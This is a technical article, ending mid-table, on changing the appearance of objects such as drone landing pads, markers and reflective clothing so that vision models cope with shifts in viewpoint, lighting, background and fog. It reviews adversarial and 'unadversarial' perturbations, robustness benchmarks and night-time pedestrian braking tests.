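# Designing the appearance of objects to make vision models robust to distribution shift

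## What distribution shift is and when the object can be changed

Computer vision models turn a camera image into an answer, such as the name of an object or its place in the picture. Developers train these models on large collections of example images, and the models usually do well on new images that resemble the examples and worse on images that don't. Most remedies change the model or the training images. A less common remedy is to change how the object looks, which is possible when whoever runs the vision system also owns the object it has to find.

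Suppose a delivery drone has to find a landing pad on a flat roof, and its developers trained its model on pictures taken from straight overhead in clear weather. If the drone arrives low, from the side and in fog, the pad is the same but its image differs from the training images in several ways at once. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) proposed optimising objects for the models that must recognise them. Its motivating cases included a landing pad and a factory robot that meets parts in unfamiliar poses or through a poor camera. Fog remains a serious obstacle. In the related task of spotting drones from the ground, *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026) reported a 96% fall in detection performance between clear air and the thickest simulated fog.

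### Outputs, loss and test accuracy

A classifier takes a whole image and gives a score to each class on a fixed list (landing pad, swimming pool, skylight and so on). It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. A detector also locates objects. For each one it finds, it returns a class, a confidence and a box defined by the coordinates of two opposite corners. The drone needs the location to steer towards the pad. Some systems use neither a class nor a box. In the simulated landing task of Salman and colleagues, for example, the drone uses only the pad's horizontal position relative to itself.

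The loss is a single number that measures how wrong a model's output is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right class. If the drone's model gives "landing pad" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. For a model that outputs a position, a common choice is the squared error, so an estimate 3 metres off has nine times the loss of an estimate 1 metre off.

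The gradient holds one slope for each adjustable quantity, which gives how fast the loss rises as that quantity increases. During training, software computes the gradient with respect to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the weights stay fixed, the same calculation can show how making any one pixel slightly brighter or darker would affect the loss. Optimised patterns, surface designs computed to lower a model's error on the object that carries them, depend on this pixel gradient.

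Before release, developers run the trained model on labelled images they have set aside. The share it labels correctly is its test accuracy, which predicts performance fairly well on further images from the same source but poorly on any others. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes an unnamed company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognise that texture.

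### How the image changes while the answer stays the same

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model is trained on and the images it is used on. Dive into Deep Learning points out that no method can handle unrestricted shift, since the images might stay the same while all the labels swap. The shifts that matter for object design are milder ones, called covariate shift, where the images change but the rule connecting an image to its correct label does not. Anything that changes the image but not the correct label is a nuisance factor, and the main ones are viewpoint, lighting and background. A corruption, such as blur, sensor noise, frost or fog, degrades the whole image.

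The table below shows one pad under each of these changes. The pad is round and grey with a white marking, and it is 50 metres from the camera in every row. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The figures are illustrative.

| Condition | White marking | Grey surface | Difference | Outline in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, from overhead | 230 | 80 | 150 | 80 × 80 |
| Viewpoint: 30 degrees above the roof | 230 | 80 | 150 | 80 × 40 |
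| Lighting: half as much light | 115 | 40 | 75 | 80 × 80 |
| Background: grass in place of concrete | 230 | 80 | 150 | 80 × 80 |
| Corruption: fog with 100 metres' visibility | 207 | 173 | 34 | 80 × 80 |

A change of viewpoint moves pixels around. From the low angle, the circle flattens into an ellipse and the pad fills half as many pixels as before. The label stays the same, but the correct box changes to follow the new outline. When Duong, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made synthetic bad-weather copies of building-site photographs in *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision*, they could reuse the original boxes for fog, rain and darkness, but they had to recompute them when they shrank the scene to imitate a distant view.

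Dimmer light reduces every value by about the same factor, so the marking remains nearly three times as bright as the surface around it. A mast's shadow, however, can add a false edge across the pad, and glare can hide part of the marking. Strong sun may also cause false alarms. In *Visual Marker Search for Autonomous Drone Landing in Diverse Urban Environments* (2026), a simulated drone flying a spiral search pattern raised more of them in clear conditions, possibly because sunlit surfaces resembled the marker.

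A new background matters even though it doesn't change the pad's own pixels, because a model trained only on images of pads on pale concrete may have learned to rely on the concrete.

Fog has a standard formula, which *Into the Fog* (2024) sets out as follows:

I = I₀ · T + A · (1 − T), with T = e^(−βd) and β = −ln(0.05) / V

Here I₀ is the brightness in clear air, I the brightness in fog, d the distance to the object, V the visibility and A the brightness of the fog itself, assumed to be 200 in the table. T is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera. When visibility is 100 metres, β is 0.03 per metre, so T is 0.22 at 50 metres. The fog removes 78% of the contrast between marking and surface and adds its own pale light to both. Colour fades too. Fog droplets scatter all visible colours about equally, as *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026)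 explains, so even a bright yellow pad looks closer to the neutral tone of its surroundings.

Researchers differ in how they classify changes such as lighting, viewpoint and background. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) counts lighting, weather and image quality as distribution shift and puts viewpoint under a separate heading. *CouCE* (2026), a paper on image retrieval, groups viewpoint with lighting and pose and treats background separately. *Renormaly* (2026), a paper on industrial inspection, makes a distinction that may be more useful to practitioners: software can imitate new lighting or a new background in existing pictures, but a new viewpoint requires new pictures.

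### What a designer can change

Someone who wants the drone to land in fog can change the model, its training images or the pad. They might choose a different network or training procedure, train on real or simulated images of pads in fog, or give the pad a different surface.

In *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems*, Schroder, Deng and colleagues (2025) applied the usual remedies to a real drone landing system. The drone looked for an ArUco marker, a black-and-white coded square, and its first detector was a fixed algorithm from a standard software library. This detector performed poorly at height, in sun glare and where shadows hid part of the marker. The team kept the ordinary ArUco marker but replaced the detector with a neural network. They trained it on simulated scenes with varied weather, heights and angles, adding noise and random changes in brightness and contrast.

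The available options depend on what each party controls. A road engineer may be able to choose the surface of a sign but not the software in passing cars. A roboticist may want a better pad for a commercial drone whose model came already trained. Salman and colleagues call this the fixed-model setting in the 2021 published version of their paper. Object design has the clearest advantage here because the other two options are unavailable. A factory that trains its own sorting robot may be able to change the parts and the model together, and it can still use any method that works with a fixed model.

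Many objects can be redesigned. Landing pads already carry an H, a T or a circle, chosen because these shapes are easy to recognise. Microsoft's research blog post *Unadversarial examples* gives stop signs, warehouse boxes and the floor markings that guide robots as further examples. An employer who buys the jackets for a building site can also choose what is on them, which matters if cameras there have to detect workers at dusk or in rain. In all these cases, somebody knows in advance which objects the model must recognise and has the right to alter them.

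In other settings, nobody can control how the objects look. A biologist who counts deer with a camera in the woods cannot change the animals' appearance. An airport scanner must handle whatever suitcases passengers bring, and a self-driving car must detect pedestrians whatever they are wearing. In these cases, developers can change only the model and its training images. Road signs can be redesigned within limits, because they must stay legible to human drivers and regulations fix much of their appearance.

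### From adversarial perturbations to helpful ones

The method for designing such surfaces comes from research on attacks. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a model give a wrong answer. Let x be the image, y its right answer, f the model and L the loss. The attacker looks for a change δ, with one number for each pixel, that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ

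Δ is the set of changes that the attacker permits. A common choice lets each pixel change by at most ε, an amount small enough that a person would not notice. The model's weights do not change. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a model labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a faint computed pattern was added.

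The same paper argues that such changes work because many tiny effects add up, and a linear classifier is enough to show this. For example, a classifier might read only four pixels of the pad, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies them by the weights 4, −3, −2 and 1, adds the results and subtracts 0.7 to get a score. The probability of "pad" is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and the classifier chooses "pad" when the score is above zero. On the plain pad, the four pixels are 0.8 (marking), 0.3 (surface), 0.8 (marking) and 0.3 (surface). The score is 3.2 − 0.9 − 1.6 + 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.3, which gives "pad" a probability of 57%.

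Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. The score drops by 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.0, to −0.7, and the classifier no longer finds a pad. With more pixels, much smaller changes can have the same effect. An 80 × 80 image has 6,400 pixels, so if the weights have an average absolute value of 0.02, changing each pixel by 0.01 in this way lowers the score by 1.28.

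Salman and colleagues keep this formula and reverse its aim:

minimise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ

They call the result an unadversarial example. In the four-pixel case, reversing each of the attacker's steps raises the score by 1.0. The last column of the table is for fog that halves the contrast, which happens at about 23 metres when visibility is 100 metres. The weights add up to zero, so the fog's own brightness cancels out of the score.

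| Surface | Pixel values | Score in clear air | Probability of "pad" | Score in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.3 | 57% | −0.2 |
| Adversarial | 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.2 | −0.7 | 33% | −0.7 |
| Unadversarial | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 | 1.3 | 79% | 0.3 |

The plain pad's score drops below zero in the fog, but the redesigned pad's score does not. By the same arithmetic, the classifier recognises the plain pad from up to about 12 metres in this fog and the redesigned pad from up to about 35 metres. Fog weakens the new pattern as much as the old marking, but the redesigned pad starts with a higher score. This four-pixel example does not show how a real network would behave.

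A person would not pick the winning pattern, which darkens one of the white markings and lightens part of the grey surface because, given the model's weights, those changes raise the score. Brightening all four pixels by 0.1 would not change the score. Random decoration would do no better on average, since its helpful and harmful effects tend to cancel. The designer therefore needs the gradient or a substitute for it.

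Unlike the attacker, the designer doesn't need to hide the pattern, so Δ can include bold changes anywhere on the landing pad's printable surface. But the designer controls only the pad, while the attacker in the formula edits the finished image. Salman and colleagues remark that someone who controlled every pixel could simply write the right answer into the image. The model sees a real pad through a camera, at some angle, in some weather and against some background, and the designer has to fix the pattern before knowing any of these. The pattern must therefore lower the loss on average over many possible images of the pad, rather than on a single image as in the formula above.

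## Measuring failure under new viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds

A designer needs to know where a model fails before changing an object's surface. If the drone's model detects the pad against any background but misses it whenever the camera drops below 40 degrees, a pattern optimised for new backgrounds would target the wrong problem. Measurements on the plain object also provide the baseline for judging a new design.

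### Planning the measurement

The first step is to list the nuisance factors expected in use, with a realistic range and a reference setting for each. For the landing pad, the list might look like this:

| Factor | Expected range | Reference setting |
|---|---|---|
| Camera elevation above the roof | 20 to 90 degrees | 90 degrees |
| Distance | 5 to 80 metres | 20 metres |
| Light | dusk to full sun | overcast noon |
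| Background | concrete, gravel, grass, wet roofing | concrete |
| Visibility in fog | 50 metres to clear air | clear air |

The second step is to find or build a test for each factor. Public benchmarks show which factors tend to cause errors in a given kind of model, but they contain no pictures of this pad, so the final measurement needs photographs or renderings of it.

Next, the tester varies one factor at a time and keeps the others at their reference settings. Plotting accuracy against elevation, for instance, shows the angle at which the model starts to miss the pad. If the true accuracy is 80%, a score from only 100 independent images has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a 5-point difference between two settings may be due to chance. Photographing the same scenes under both settings reduces the noise in the comparison.

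Finally, the tester varies the factors together, because a model that handles fog and low angles separately may fail when they coincide. Testing every combination soon takes too many images, since five factors with five settings each give 3,125 combinations and nine give almost two million. The tester can instead sample combinations at random. Latin hypercube sampling, a common refinement, divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are images and uses each slice exactly once, so even a modest sample covers the whole range of every factor.

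A thorough test uses both photographs and rendered images. Photographs contain real light and camera noise, but several things usually change between one photograph and the next. A renderer can move the camera by one degree and keep everything else fixed, though the images are less realistic.

### ObjectNet and the control of real photographs

Most public tests start from ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. People usually photograph a chair from the front, so ImageNet shows most objects from a few typical angles and in typical places. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) contains 50,000 new photographs in which the angle and the place vary at random.

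For ObjectNet, paid online workers photographed household objects at home. Instructions on the worker's phone named the object, the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of 50 rotations and one of three camera positions (above, to the side or at 45 degrees). Rotations are hard to describe in words, so the phone displayed an animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and the worker lined the object up with it to within about 20 degrees. Workers submitted 95,824 photographs, of which 48% were discarded, often because a worker without the right object had photographed a picture of one on a screen.

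ObjectNet has 313 classes, of which 113 also appear in ImageNet, so a model trained on ImageNet can be tested on those 113 without further training. Barbu and colleagues tested six such models, released between 2012 and 2018, and all six scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on the same classes in ImageNet. ResNet-152, a standard network of the period, reached 29% on ObjectNet, while seven people in a pilot study reached about 95%.

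The team then broke down ResNet-152's results by condition and reported gaps of 15 points between the best and worst backgrounds, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. These gaps are probably too large, because the team sorted the settings from best to worst within each class before averaging over classes. Sorting creates a gap even where the settings make no difference. The shared classes have about 164 images each, or 41 per room, so chance alone would put the best of four rooms more than 10 points above the worst. The overall drop of 40 to 45 points does not have this problem because it involves no sorting. A practitioner can avoid the problem by choosing the worst condition on one batch of images and measuring accuracy in that condition on another.

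Clutter explains part of the overall drop. A classifier gives one answer per image, but many ObjectNet photographs show other things besides the labelled object. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 relevant images and ran six models on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole photographs, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. Borji estimated that, even on generous assumptions, accuracy would remain at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. Cropping also enlarges the object in the model's input, so the experiment does not separate the effects of clutter and size. Tests of a landing pad should therefore record how many pixels the pad fills in each image.

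### Corruptions and swapped backgrounds

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019, tests models on corrupted versions of ImageNet's test photographs. Software adds noise, blur, snow, frost or fog, changes the brightness or contrast, or applies digital damage such as heavy compression, each at several strengths. The photographs carry no depth information, so the added fog does not thicken with distance as real fog does.

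In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models on these corruptions and several others. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, fell from 76.1% on clean images to an average of 41.6% across the corruptions. AlexNet (2012) fell from 56.5% to 21.6%, and a large EfficientNet, one of the strongest models at the time, fell from 85.4% to 71.9%.

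Background tests have to separate the object from its scene. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Kai Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. One set of images uses backgrounds from other pictures of the same class, and another uses backgrounds from random classes. Both sets have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a model relies on the background. Other sets remove the object entirely. In its review of earlier work, *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) reports that networks can often name the missing object from such pictures.

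A simpler test replaces the background with plain grey. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), this change lowered the accuracy of most models but raised that of the strongest ones. The weaker models had apparently relied on the background to recognize objects, while it mainly hindered the stronger ones. A tester can easily run the same test on a landing pad by filling everything around the pad with grey in the existing pictures and running the model again. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the model relies on the roof as well as the pad.

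### Effective robustness

More accurate models also tend to do better on shifted images, which makes it hard to tell whether a model copes well with the shift or is just better overall. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that drops from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate under the shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

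Their solution is to compare each model with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. They call the difference effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) is the typical shifted-test accuracy of models whose ordinary-test accuracy is acc₁. To find β, the team took standard models, trained without robustness methods or extra data, and converted each accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)). They fitted a straight line to the converted values and converted its predictions back to accuracies. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

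Two of their published results use a shifted test called ImageNetV2, a second set of photographs that other researchers collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.13% | −0.77 points |
| ResNet-152, trained on 11,000 classes | 76.18% | +2.09 points |

The two models have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, so β has almost the same value, b, for both. ResNet-50 then scores about b − 0.77 on ImageNetV2 and the other model about b + 2.09, so the other model's accuracy on these new photographs is about 2.9 percentage points higher.

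A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a change to a model raises or lowers its accuracy on shifted data. On one video-frame test, models trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They had lost so much accuracy on unshifted images that they did worse on the shifted frames than the same models without that training.

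Someone choosing a surface for one fixed model can't fit a line across many models. They can instead use the equivalent of relative robustness, which is accuracy with the new surface minus accuracy with the old one under the same shift. They should also report accuracy in ordinary conditions, since the new surface may reduce it.

A model's effective robustness on one test may also predict little about its effective robustness on another. Taori and colleagues calculated effective robustness for every corruption and every natural shift, then compared the results across models with special training or extra data. Average effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.25 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and 0.06 with effective robustness on ObjectNet. Between software fog and the hardest video frames, the correlation was about −0.6. One ResNet-50 trained on heavily distorted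 images averaged 58.3% accuracy on the corruptions, against 41.6% for the standard version, but had almost no effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A pad tested only with software fog therefore needs a separate viewpoint test.

Later models lose less accuracy under natural shifts. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text and can classify a picture by comparing it with written class names. Without training on ImageNet's labels, CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on seven natural shifts, including ObjectNet. The large drop that Barbu and colleagues measured in 2019 therefore applies to earlier models, which learned from ImageNet alone.

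The gain depended partly on using CLIP without adapting it to ImageNet. Fitting a classifier to CLIP's features with ImageNet's training images raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but lowered ObjectNet accuracy by 3.8 points. A team that adapts a general model to its own photographs of landing pads should repeat the tests under shifted conditions afterwards.

### Rendered tests

The best-known early study with rendered objects is *Strike (With) a Pose* (2019), by Michael Alcorn and colleagues. They rotated 3D models of familiar objects, mostly from traffic scenes, and recorded which poses a classifier got wrong. According to *MAPS* (2026), by Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, the networks misclassified most possible poses. *MAPS* also compares later tests, which cover more objects and factors.

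| Test | Objects | What the renderer varies |
|---|---|---|
| *Strike (With) a Pose* (2019) | 30 | Pose |
| ViewFool (2022) | 100 | Camera position, with a search for views that cause errors |
| PUG:ImageNet (2023) | 724, in 151 classes | Background, size, texture, orientation and light |
| MAPS (2026) | 2,618, in 560 classes | Camera, light and background |

ViewFool also released ImageNet-V, a set of the difficult views it found. PUG:ImageNet consists of finished images, so users cannot add an object or try a new angle. MAPS comes with its rendering software, as does 3DB, which Salman, Ilyas and others released in 2021 for finding the conditions under which a vision model fails. Such software suits a designer best, because they can load a 3D model of the real pad and render it over the range of conditions expected on site.

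MAPS has nine adjustable factors. Four set the camera's direction around the object, elevation, distance and roll (rotation about the line of sight). Three set the lamp's direction, elevation and power, and two set the hue and saturation of a plain background.

A low score on rendered images is weak evidence of model failure if the rendered object doesn't resemble the real one. Galella and colleagues therefore inspected every object by eye and then checked that a standard model could recognise it under at least one setting of the nine factors. A search program rendered six images at a time, each with its own setting, and ranked them by the probability that the model gave to the right class. It then chose its next settings closer to the higher-ranked ones. The search stopped when the model gave the right answer or the program ran out of attempts.

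ResNet-50 recognised 99.5% of the objects in at least one setting, and even AlexNet recognised 98.6%. All three models in the check failed to recognise five objects. Most of these were long, such as a bullet train and a chain, and looked tiny at the closest permitted distance. When the team let the camera move closer, one of the models recognised all five. The check rules out badly made objects, but it does not show that a person could recognise the object in every image of the main test, since some images show it from far away or from below.

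For the main test, the team chose 100 classes and rendered 5,000 images of each object using Latin hypercube sampling. They ran 20 models trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to transformers and convolutional networks of the early 2020s. For each image they recorded the margin, the model's score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin is positive when the answer is right, and its size shows how close the model was to changing its answer. They then used regression to estimate how strongly each factor affected the margin.

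Distance had the largest effect overall, and both it and elevation were among the top three factors for every model. Errors increased sharply at very high and very low camera angles. Roll and background saturation also mattered, while the three lighting factors mattered less. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet had matching scores on both ImageNet and MAPS, but they responded differently to background saturation and light power.

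The ranking of factors depends on the range the team chose for each one. Distance varied by a factor of eight, and the regression measured each factor's effect relative to its own range. If a drone always looks for the pad from 15 to 25 metres away, distance may matter much less than shadow. The designer should therefore rerun the analysis with ranges that match the site instead of relying on the published ranking.

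### Viewpoint tests of recent image encoders

Many current systems start with a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers, called features, that other software can use. Developers often leave the encoder frozen, which means they don't change its weights. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the features of seven frozen encoders carry over from one viewpoint to another.

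The evaluation used real images of objects from 15 classes, including sofas, sinks and toy cows, taken from angles up to 90 degrees apart. The features of each small patch in the reference images were stored with the patch's correct label. Each patch of a new view was then labelled using the 30 most similar stored patches. The score is the overlap between the predicted and correct regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes, so a perfect score is 1. The reference images came from 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees in the easiest version and from 0 degrees only in the hardest.

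| Encoder | Four reference angles | One reference angle | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 5% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 7% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 12% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 15% |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 23% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 31% |

The best encoders lost little, even with a single reference angle. Most of the decline came with the first small changes of angle. Only TIPS lost more than a tenth of its starting score in a single 15-degree step, between 15 and 30 degrees. The results behind each average varied a good deal, so small differences between encoders may not hold for other objects. Viewpoint may still be a minor problem for a designer whose system uses DINOv3, while one using TIPS probably has more to gain from a better surface.

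Encoders also retain information about the viewpoint. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) rendered pairs of spheres and adjusted the camera to keep their centres on the same two pixels. A linear formula could still estimate the viewing direction from the frozen features of eight models. For camera positions well outside the range used to fit the formula, the average error was 6 to 8 degrees with seven models and 22 degrees with the eighth. A small network that used only measurements of the spheres and their shadows was equally accurate within that range, but its error outside it was 63 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. With scanned real objects, the features encoded direction differently for each pair, so the result for spheres may not carry over to a working drone.

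Ding separated test views close to a camera position used in fitting from distant ones, and this split is useful for any viewpoint test. If the developers of a pad detector trained it on pictures from 60 to 90 degrees, they should report its accuracy at 70 degrees separately from its accuracy at 30. A combined score would mostly depend on how many test pictures fell in each range.

### Robot policies and combined changes

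Robots that handle objects increasingly use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten of these models on simulated tasks such as picking up a can of soup. It varied the camera, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the image noise and the layout of objects. The table gives success rates for five of the models under the four changes most relevant to this topic.

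| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| π₀-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 75.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% |

Changes to the camera included moving it up to twice as far away, shifting it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, and turning it by 2 to 10 degrees. These changes cut the success rates of three of the five policies from above 94% to below 20%. The two OpenVLA-OFT rows suggest that wrist cameras explain some of the differences between policies. A wrist camera moves with the robot's hand, so its view changes little when the main camera is moved. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with black, three policies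 with wrist cameras still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time.

High scores with new backgrounds or extra objects don't necessarily show that a policy recognises the target object. Fei and colleagues found that several policies coped well with both changes but succeeded considerably less often when the team moved the target object. They conclude that the policies had partly memorised where the object usually was. A new surface on the object would do little for a policy that goes to a remembered position, so a designer should test new object positions as well as new backgrounds before concluding that the policy recognises the object.

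The same study measured what happens when two changes occur together. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with each change alone, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Fei and colleagues define their measure of interaction as a covariance among the successful trials. With a little algebra, it is negative exactly when:

s₁₁ < (s₁₀ × s₀₁) / s₀₀

The right-hand side is the expected success rate if each change removes the same share of successes with or without the other. For OpenVLA-OFT under camera changes and noise, it is 59.7% × 76.7% / 97.1%, or about 47%. In 2,000 trials for each single change and each pair, the team consistently found negative values, meaning that combined changes reduced success more than the separate results predicted. For a landing pad tested separately in fog and at low angles, the same calculation would probably overestimate the success rate under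 both together.

### Averages and worst cases

An average score doesn't show which directions the model fails from. Suppose a tester photographs two pads from 12 directions, evenly spaced around a circle, and the model recognises each pad in nine pictures, so both score 75%. The first pad's three failures are scattered, so a drone that takes several pictures as it moves will soon get one that the model recognises. The second pad's failures are next to each other, so a drone that approaches from that side may never find the pad, however many pictures it takes.

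*Objaverse* (2022) presents a large collection of 3D objects and tests how much classification depends on viewing angle, using images of each object rendered from 12 random orientations. It reports the share of all images that a model classifies correctly and the share of objects that the model classifies correctly in at least one of the 12 images. The second score was far higher, so the models could recognise many of the objects, but only from favourable angles.

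A worst-case score counts an object as recognised only if the model is right from every angle, whereas a best-case score requires only one correct view. The worst-case score can never exceed the average. If a model gets 11 of 12 views right for every object in a test, its average is 92%, its best-case score is 100% and its worst-case score is zero. A worst-case result from ViewFool is therefore not comparable with a random-view result from another test, even for the same model and objects.

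Searching for bad views lowers the score further than random sampling does, because a search can find failures that random sampling misses. If the model fails in 1% of possible views, 100 random pictures have a 37% chance of containing no failure. It takes about 300 pictures to cut that chance to 5%. A search program uses earlier results to choose the next view, so it may find the views where the model fails much sooner. Galella and colleagues did the opposite search, looking for a view of each MAPS object that the model could recognise.

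Video allows a smaller version of the same test. Taori and colleagues took one frame from each clip and scored the model on the worst of the frames within ten steps on either side. People see almost no difference between these frames, so the score measures how often a tiny movement changes the model's answer. For a drone, the tester can do this with an ordinary recording of an approach.

The score that matters depends on how the system uses the model. The average over the flight path is a reasonable guide if the drone can circle and try again, but the worst approach matters more if it has one chance to find the pad before its battery runs out. In either case, the search should cover only views the drone could have. A pad seen exactly edge-on fills almost no pixels, so no surface design can help. The tester should also look at the worst pictures, because if people cannot find the pad in them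 either, the drone may need a different flight path.

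## Choosing between conspicuous colours, coded tags and optimised patterns

Once the measurements show where a model fails, the designer must choose how to mark the object. A conspicuous colour or reflective material makes the object stand out from its surroundings. A fiducial marker is a fixed coded tag, such as an AprilTag, that special software finds and reads. An optimised pattern is computed for an existing vision model.

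The choice depends mainly on which systems have to recognise the object and whether the designer can change their software. A building firm can add a tag reader to its own cameras, but not to the cars that drive past the site. Distance and viewing angle also matter, because a camera may not resolve a tag's small cells. Some objects also have to work for people. For example, drivers must still be able to notice a worker's jacket and read the word "stop" on a stop sign.

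### Bright colours and reflective clothing

Salman and colleagues call painting a landing pad bright yellow an ad hoc choice, because it is based on how people recognise things, and models often rely on other features. They accept that a model trained on yellow pads might find them more easily in poor visibility. In one of their simulations, however, they gave a jet a lighter, white surface because visibility was poor, and a classifier that had not been retrained did worse on it than on the standard jet.

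Tests of automatic emergency braking give evidence from real cars. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 models for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. Each car approached a crossing at 40 km/h in the dark while an adult-sized dummy moved across its path. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

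- black clothing
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips, 3 centimetres wide, on the limbs and joints
- white clothing

The jacket and strips were retroreflective, which means that they send light back towards its source and so look bright to a driver sitting behind the headlights. Strips on the joints also help people recognise the movement of a walking person. The crossing had no road lighting, 10 lux or the federally recommended 20 lux. The team ran each combination up to three times with the dummy crossing from each side, for 167 runs in total. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reductions with low-beam headlights:

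| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
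| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the CX-5 in 88%, while the Forester hit it once in 53 runs. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips, although at 20 lux the CX-5 had cut its speed by 84% when the dummy wore the same black clothing without them. The jacket helped the CX-5 on the darker crossings but not at 20 lux, and the CR-V never responded to it.

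Adding light was safer than changing clothing, though it did not help reliably. With black clothing and no road lighting, switching from low to high beams increased the CR-V's speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the CX-5's from 30% to 68%. Kidd and Spivey found no evidence that extra road lighting made braking worse. With white clothing, the CR-V's speed reduction fell from 95% to 62% when road lighting increased from 10 to 20 lux, but each figure comes from six runs at most.

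Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent fabric, not on black. AAA, the American motoring association, tested such clothing in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). It used four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years, again at 40 km/h. The dummy wore either ordinary clothing or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that met the highest US visibility class. Each car made five runs in each condition, and the night runs used low beams without street lighting. The table shows how many times out of five each car avoided the dummy.

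| Car | Day, ordinary | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
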